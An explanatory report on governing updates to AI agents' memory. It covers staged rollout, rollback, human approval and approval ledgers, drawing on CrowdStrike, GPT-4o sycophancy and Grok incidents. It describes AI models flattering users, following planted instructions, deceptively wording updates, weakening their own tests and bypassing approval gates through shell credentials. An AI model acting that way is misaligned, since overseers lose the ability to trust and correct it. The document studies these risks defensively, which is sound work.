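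On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the crash had by then disabled millions of Windows devices.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. The definition for this kind of file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value. The validator, software that checks each file before release, was also written for 21 inputs and passed it. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read beyond the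 end of its list and crashed Windows.

A person reading the file would probably have missed the fault too, because the file followed the official definition and the reviewer would have had to know that the program didn't. A staged rollout would very likely have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers, about a hundredth as many would have crashed.

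Rollback did much less, because withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Customers and partners worked around the clock to restore them, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to be back online.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, the validator and the tests, and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. The company now tests every new configuration file and releases it to a canary group first, then to larger and larger groups, and measures for a period after each step. Customers can choose when and where to install the files. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code.

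Agent owners could easily make the same mistake, because a memory entry looks less risky than a new version of the program. CrowdStrike said it released the file partly because it trusted the validator and because earlier files of this type had worked. Past successes are weak evidence that an update will work when it does something new.

### A trial that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had retrained the model, which changed its weights rather than its memory, but the case is still relevant because OpenAI had used both human testers and a small trial with users, and their results conflicted.

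OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The new model was in use for around five days. A slower rollout would have reduced the exposure, though the same measurements might have looked just as good at each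 stage.

In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied on such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't be expected to show when it pleases them too much.

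OpenAI said it would let people block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

Running a larger trial doesn't correct a biased measurement. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, each as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, so a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15, more than the 0.05 the gate required. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. About three series would have contained no harmful updates by chance, so the gate failed in almost every series that had one. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 results per update made no difference.

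In a second version, the software estimated the evaluator's bias by comparing its scores with those of a more trusted procedure, then subtracted that bias. No harmful updates got through, but with 5,000 results per update, the gate failed to accept about a third of the beneficial ones. Lonkar chose these numbers to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

### How much exposure matches a 13.6% catch rate?

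If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful updates, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, expected harm falls to 86.4% of its previous level. Cutting mean exposure from 20 days to 17.3 (20 × 0.864 = 17.28) reduces harm by the same amount. If a typical bad entry affects all of the agent's work, the owner could match the reviewer by removing it less than three days sooner.

Staged rollout can do more, but only if the trial detects the harm. Suppose each update goes to 5% of the work for two days, which is an exposure of 0.1 days. If the trial detects a share c of harmful updates, and the rest go on to cause 20 days of exposure, the mean is

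E = 0.1 + 20(1 − c)

| Share detected in the trial | Mean exposure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1 days |
| 14% | 17.3 days |
| 50% | 10.1 days |
| 90% | 2.1 days |

A trial that detects one harmful update in seven is therefore as good as the reviewer. Gandalf's results suggest that a company with plenty of data can detect far more when the failures are easy to measure. For an agent with few tasks and subtle failures, a trial could detect almost no harmful updates, and staging would then only delay the harm.

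The comparison doesn't account for harm that is complete the first time it happens, because it assumes that harm grows steadily with exposure. Suppose an agent adopts a rule to attach the full log whenever it reports an error to a supplier, and the log contains a password. Once the first report is sent, removing the rule can't undo that disclosure, whether it is removed after 20 days, 17 days or a minute. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of such rules before they take effect still prevents that share of the disclosures.

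If only some tasks trigger the harm, the expected loss is

F × [1 − (1 − a)^m]

where F is the loss from the event, a is the chance that one task triggers it, and m is the number of tasks before somebody removes the update. Suppose the agent does 100 tasks a day and one in 1,000 would disclose the password. Over 20 days the chance of a disclosure is 86%, and over 17.3 days it is 82%. Cutting the exposure reduces the expected loss by about 5%, so it is worth much less than the reviewer's 13.6%.

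Staging still helps if the harm is separate for each customer. A rule that deletes customers' files would affect only the 5% in the canary group, if somebody noticed before the next stage. But disclosing a password just once can do all the harm. Google says its calculation of what a canary saves doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks.

Lonkar suggests a trial period for agents that can change records or start outside processes. During the trial, either a person approves the agent's actions or the agent runs in shadow mode, where it works on real requests but the software doesn't carry out its actions. Shadow mode could reveal the password in the attachment before anyone sent it. But it can't show how a customer would have replied, so it suits short tasks better than long conversations.

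### What a short trial misses

A trial with no failures doesn't prove that an update is safe. If an update causes a failure in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tasks is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For the support agent, which handles 10,000 requests a day, that would mean 100 failures a day after full release.

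Only tasks that use the update should count as tests of it. If the agent needs a particular skill in one task out of 50, a trial of 300 tasks tests the skill about six times. Even if the skill works all six times, its failure rate could still be nearly 40%. A rule about closing the accounts at the end of the quarter would pass any two-day trial held mid-quarter, because the agent would never use it.

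Some failures also take time to appear. In one Azure release, a new driver conflicted with old firmware, and computers crashed between 24 and 72 hours after the update. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right release, but a trial that ended on the first day would have missed them. Gandalf therefore keeps examining a release for weeks.

A delayed failure can also make the wrong update look responsible. Li and colleagues describe a faulty update that deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. When a later, harmless update tried to use the folder and failed, Gandalf flagged that update as the cause. The same mistake could happen with the agent that saves a backup in a temporary folder and later empties it. Restoring the memory from just before the failed database upgrade would leave both conflicting rules in place.

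Longer trials reveal more of these failures but delay useful updates, including fixes. An owner can shorten the trial and keep monitoring after full release, as long as the software can still undo the update weeks later.

### Why restoring memory is harder than restoring code

When a company rolls back a faulty program, new requests run on the old code. But removing a bad memory entry may not restore an agent's old behaviour, because the agent may have used that entry to write other entries.

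Suppose the staging server moves back to port 22 but the agent's note still lists 2222. Before anyone notices, the agent copies the outdated number into a skill for installing websites and into a summary of the company's servers. A second agent then saves the summary in its own memory. Deleting the original note leaves three wrong copies. Restoring the first agent's whole memory to an earlier date would remove its copies, along with any useful entries saved since, but the second agent would still have the error.

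*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to entries derived from a memory that has become invalid. Without repair, agents remained exposed to invalidated memory in 69.8% to 94.3% of cases. The researchers' software withdraws every entry that depends on the bad one, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and checks each rebuilt entry before returning it to use. This reduced exposure to zero and recovered over 90% of the valid entries that a full repair would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But the researchers gave the software complete records of which entries had influenced which others.

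An entry derived from a bad memory isn't necessarily wrong. The website skill might contain ten correct steps besides the port number, and the agent might have confirmed some of them from other sources. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes software that checks for independent support before withdrawing anything and then repeats only the affected parts of the work.

All of these methods depend on records of origin, which show where an entry came from and where its content went. The following records would be enough to trace the port error:

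| Record | Use in the port example |
|---|---|
| The agent and session that wrote the entry | Finds the conversation in which the agent saved the note |
| The document or result behind it | Shows that the number came from an old configuration file |
| The earlier entries it depends on, and their versions | Links the skill and the summary to the note |
| Every edit, with its date and author | Shows when the wrong number entered the skill |
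| Stores and agents that received a copy | Finds the second agent |
| Actions that relied on it | Finds the failed logins and any work done on the wrong machine |

Some memory software records part of this. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, the channel it used, a trust score and a history of changes, so an owner can isolate everything one agent wrote. Munirathinam found that the most useful part of memorywire's format for recovering a poisoned memory store was the record of each memory's source.

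Links between entries are harder to record. A log can show that the agent had read 30 entries before writing a new one, but not which of them it used. *MemShift* (2026) concludes that such a log only approximates the true dependencies. If the software treats all 30 as sources, removing one bad entry may also withdraw many good ones. If the agent has to name its sources instead, it may leave some out. *MemTX* (2026) can also trace and withdraw derived entries, but it has the same limit because it never repairs unrecorded derivations.

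There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

Current products offer a version history. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the product logs which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove sensitive content from the history. Hermes Agent automatically saves snapshots of files so that users can undo destructive operations, according to Nous Research. Restoring a single file is simple in either product, but the owner still has to find the other entries that repeat its error.

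Restoring an agent's memory, even perfectly, doesn't undo the actions it took based on that memory. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always roll back an agent's internal information but can reverse its effects on the outside world only in part. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates effects that a second action can offset, such as a message sent in error, from those that nothing can reverse, such as a deleted archive or a completed payment. It recommends that an undo screen mark the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't assume everything is back to normal.

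If the support company withdraws its rule after a week, the software can delete the rule in a second and use the log to reopen the requests that the rule closed. But somebody still has to write to the affected customers, and some may already have bought from a competitor.

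## Which updates should still need a person's approval?

Restoring an agent's earlier memory can't undo a payment or the disclosure of a password. To prevent this kind of harm, a check has to happen before the agent first acts on the update, as human approval does. A person may also know things that no test covers, can take responsibility for the decision, and is independent of an agent whose aims may differ from the owner's.

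### What a person adds

An owner can sometimes prevent irreversible harm without approving the update itself. A rule that lets an agent pay invoices does nothing until the agent tries to pay one, so the owner could approve each payment instead. But with 500 invoices a month, the owner would probably soon be approving payments without reading them. Even at eight seconds each, the pace of Yan's per-action group, the approvals would take more than an hour. Spending ten minutes reviewing the rule would be quicker and allow more thought.

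An owner may know things that nobody has written into a test, such as that the company is moving its staging server on Friday, or that a customer is suing and must get no automatic emails. People can also notice problems that nobody has a measure for, as when OpenAI's expert testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off. This is a good reason to ask someone with the relevant knowledge, rather than whoever is on duty. If the knowledge will matter again, the owner should also turn it into a test or a protected rule, because a reviewer may not remember it next time.

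Approval also gives customers and auditors a named person to hold responsible. That may make the reviewer more careful, but a signature doesn't prevent harm by itself. A reviewer who has to read 200 proposals a week could get the blame for a rule whose effects nobody could have foreseen. A company can make one person responsible for an agent's whole memory without having that person approve every change.

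The agent's aims are the hardest thing to judge. An agent may be trying to raise its test score, or following instructions that somebody planted in a document, and it writes both the update and the explanation for it. An independent reviewer who can't foresee what an honest update will do is even less able to judge a deceptive one, because the agent can word it so that no fault is visible. In the formula d = v × r, v could then be close to zero, and careful reading wouldn't help.

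People can judge what an agent should be allowed to do much better than how well an instruction will work, because deciding on a permission doesn't require predicting effects. An owner can't tell from the text whether "always return a concrete answer" will improve the agent's work, but does know whether the agent should be allowed to spend money, read personnel files or change its own tests. If an update's author is deceptive, the owner's approval is a reliable check only if the software enforces permissions outside the agent's memory. Otherwise, a rule about "the standard format for settled invoices" could start payments without looking like a request for permission.

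### When is a review worth the attention?

The owner should ask a person about an update if

p × d × E × L > t × w + D

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents. As before, p is the chance that the update is harmful, d is the reviewer's catch rate for that kind of update, and E × L is the loss if a harmful update takes effect. Here, p is the chance that remains after the update has passed any automated tests. On the right side, t is the number of minutes the review takes, w is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and D is the extra harm that gets past other reviews because this one has tired or delayed the reviewer.

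D, the harm from lost attention, can be larger than the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose an agent proposes one risky update a day, with an expected loss of $500. A reviewer catches the harm 60% of the time when reading only that update, but 40% of the time when also reading 39 routine ones. Reviewing the routine updates then adds 0.2 × $500 = $100 of expected harm a day, or about $2.50 per routine update. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and a routine update takes one minute to review, D is about two and a half times the cost of the time.

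The rule leaves out the value of good updates that a reviewer wrongly refuses, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. It also covers only two options, asking a reviewer or accepting the update automatically. If an update is risky and a reviewer is unlikely to recognise the harm, it may be better to refuse it without asking anyone.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose a similar arrangement for agents' actions. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Huang and Zhou warn that sorting too finely makes the lists hard to maintain. They didn't test the arrangement on reviewers. In DORA's surveys, requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with performance.

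In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed past reviews to see how outcomes would have changed if software had skipped some of them. One rule skipped code changes that touched only documentation. Combined with reusing decisions on identical changes, it would have avoided 8.5% of reviews, and the outcome would have differed from the human decision in about 1% of those.

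A second rule skipped review for short translations on low-risk subjects if they passed checks of terminology and structure. It would have avoided another 8.2% of translation reviews, but people had edited the text in about 63% of those cases. Many of the edits may only have improved the style, so the figure isn't an error rate. Still, it shows that updates that look routine to the person writing a rule may not look routine to reviewers. Before exempting a class of updates, an owner could check how often people rejected or edited such updates in the past.

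The agent shouldn't classify its own updates. Software can sort them by their source, the file they change, and the tools or permissions they mention. A person can check a random sample of the updates that skipped review.

### Four updates

The figures in this table are invented, based on assumed costs of $1 per minute of review and $2.50 in lost attention per request.

| Update | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of review |
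|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting preference | 1 in 100 | $20 | 60% | $0.12 | $3.50 |
| Fact from an untrusted web page | 1 in 20 | $1,000 | 5% | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Rule permitting payments | 1 in 20 | $10,000 | 60% | $300 | $12.50 |
| Edit to the agent's tests | 1 in 20 | $3,600 | 60% | $108 | $12.50 |

The software can save a user's preference for writing dates with the day first without asking, and let the user delete it later. The preference should apply only to text written for that user, because another program might read 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April.

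The web page gives a new download address for a program that the company uses. A reviewer can tell almost nothing from the text about whether the address is genuine or malicious, so the assumed catch rate is only 5%. Asking for a review isn't worthwhile at that rate, but accepting the note automatically would cost an expected $50. The software should keep the note out of use until a source that the owner already trusts, such as the supplier's own website, confirms the address. If no such source confirms or refutes it, the software could show a person where the note came from and what the search found. If this raised the catch rate to 50%, a review would prevent an expected $25 of harm and be worth its cost.

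The payment rule lets the agent pay invoices under $500 from existing suppliers. Such rules are rare and the possible loss is large, so a person should decide whether to approve them. The payment software should also enforce the $500 limit and a daily maximum. Huang and Zhou recommend layers of containment like this, including budget caps, because harmful actions can get past an approval gate.

An edit that disables the tests causes losses by letting through later updates that the tests would have stopped. If the tests normally stop 90% of the 0.2 harmful updates a day in the invented example, disabling the tests for 20 working days lets through 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 more harmful updates. At $1,000 each, they account for the $3,600 loss in the table.

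An owner shouldn't rely on the routing rule for this fourth update, because the estimate of p comes partly from the tests the agent wants to change. Weaker tests would make later updates look safer and so exempt more of them from review. The same is true of edits to the approval settings. The agent may suggest such edits, but a person should always decide and make the change from an account the agent can't use. A run of earlier approvals shouldn't remove this requirement.

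### What the reviewer needs to see

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues also shows which information helps reviewers. Four groups of 20 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, and each group's display included more information than the previous group's.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
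| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Arranging it around the combined effect may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Volunteers did equally badly with the two fullest displays when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 such requests in each group.

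The fullest display took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs about $0.28 at $1 a minute. It cut harmful approvals by 31 percentage points, so the extra time is worth the cost if the expected harm is more than about $0.90 per request. This ignores the small rise in wrongly refused requests. The gain could be quite different for memory updates.

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action as recorded by trusted software, its combined effect, and the evidence for each claim, including any gaps. For an update, the display should also include test results and the update's origin. A request to approve the payment rule might look like this invented one:

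| Information | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Owner's earlier instruction | "Ask me before you spend money" |
| Exact change | Pay invoices under $500 from existing suppliers without asking |
| Consequence | Last month, this would have covered 340 invoices worth $61,000 |
| Test results | 338 correct payments and 2 duplicates; no test included a change of bank details |
| Origin | The agent wrote the rule after reading a supplier's email about a late payment |

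The tests leave out a common fraud, in which somebody poses as a supplier and sends new bank details. An accountant would probably notice this gap, but an engineer who maintains the agent might not. Knowing where the update came from would also give either of them a reason to ask whether the email was genuine.

Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may trust a summary that confidently states the wrong consequences, and they haven't yet tested how often reviewers would notice. The software that writes the summary should therefore not rely on the agent's own account.

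Reviewers also need few enough requests to read each one properly, and something substantial to judge in each. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than permission requests. Software can settle many of the clearer cases first. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automatic gate with no person involved cut the number of malicious runs in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 of 120 to 6. They suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide.

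### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

Even careful approval doesn't help if the update changes afterwards. Suppose the owner approves a rule allowing payments under $500, and the agent then raises the limit to $5,000. If the log records only that the owner approved "the payment rule", a reader couldn't tell that the limit had changed.

The design in *Guarded Commits* prevents this by recording the approval in a form that software can check. The record includes the reviewer's identity, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the version of the approval policy and a hash of the approved text. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The software stores the record in a ledger that it can add to but not alter.

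A separate program holds the only credential, such as a password or key, that can carry out the action. It goes ahead only if

- the steps that led to the action included the required approval
- the decision was made under the policy and ledger state fixed at the start
- the text matches the approved hash
- any reused or automated decision meets the policy's conditions

Raising the limit to $5,000 would change the hash, so the program would reject the change. If the reviewer edits the rule before approving it, the record links the original, the edit and the result. The software can reuse an earlier decision only if the policy and all relevant evidence match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. Even then, it must write a new record. Under these strict conditions, reuse saves little work in code review, where exact repeats would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews.

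Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed records from 271,035 past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. Wherever the data included the approved text, the software reproduced its hash. They haven't compared the design with an ordinary approval system in use, and they stress that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer made the right decision.

They designed it for irreversible actions outside the software, but an owner can usually undo a change to memory. This record-keeping would be excessive for a formatting preference but makes more sense for payment rules and edits to tests, where a single use could do lasting damage.

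The protection also depends on the agent having no other way to make the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. An agent that can edit its rule file from the command line can bypass an approval gate built into its memory tool.

### How a change to Grok evaded review

People can evade review too. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody got around review at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and changed the instructions for the version of its chatbot Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service.

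xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but its statement, which VentureBeat published in full, admitted that somebody had circumvented it. The company didn't explain how. In February, an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, so that it would censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

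xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second could prevent another unauthorised edit. The other two would help people notice a bad change after release.

Two months later, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. xAI traced the behaviour to a code update on 7 July that accidentally reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The check xAI promised in May covered edits to the prompt, but these instructions came in through other code.

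An owner who requires approval for memory updates has the same problem. The requirement needs to cover every way text can reach the model, including code updates, shared folders and direct edits by staff.

### Two legal models

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current text, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

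Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under Annex III, while one that only manages a calendar normally wouldn't.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every change. It gives people the power to intervene, which helps only if they notice a problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. The experiments on approval support that concern, since what reviewers see and how many requests they get may matter more than warnings about bias.

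The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a class of changes approved in advance by submitting a plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

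For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from newer machines. The plan would specify the machines, the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. *PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that an FDA official advised manufacturers to include enough detail for reviewers to be confident that the changes are safe and effective. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

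EU law has a similar provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes made by a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. An agent that can save any lesson would have trouble meeting that condition, but restricting it to certain kinds of entry, within set limits, would make the condition easier to meet.

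The FDA's model works better than approving each change when updates are frequent and predictable. An owner could let an agent save any formatting preference that applies to one user, is no longer than 200 characters, and passes a test showing that names, dates and amounts keep their meaning. One careful decision about this class of updates and its test would then cover thousands of changes. The model works less well for lessons from unexpected failures, because the owner can't describe them in advance. A rule permitting payments would need separate approval because it falls outside the owner's plan, and so would any change to the plan itself.
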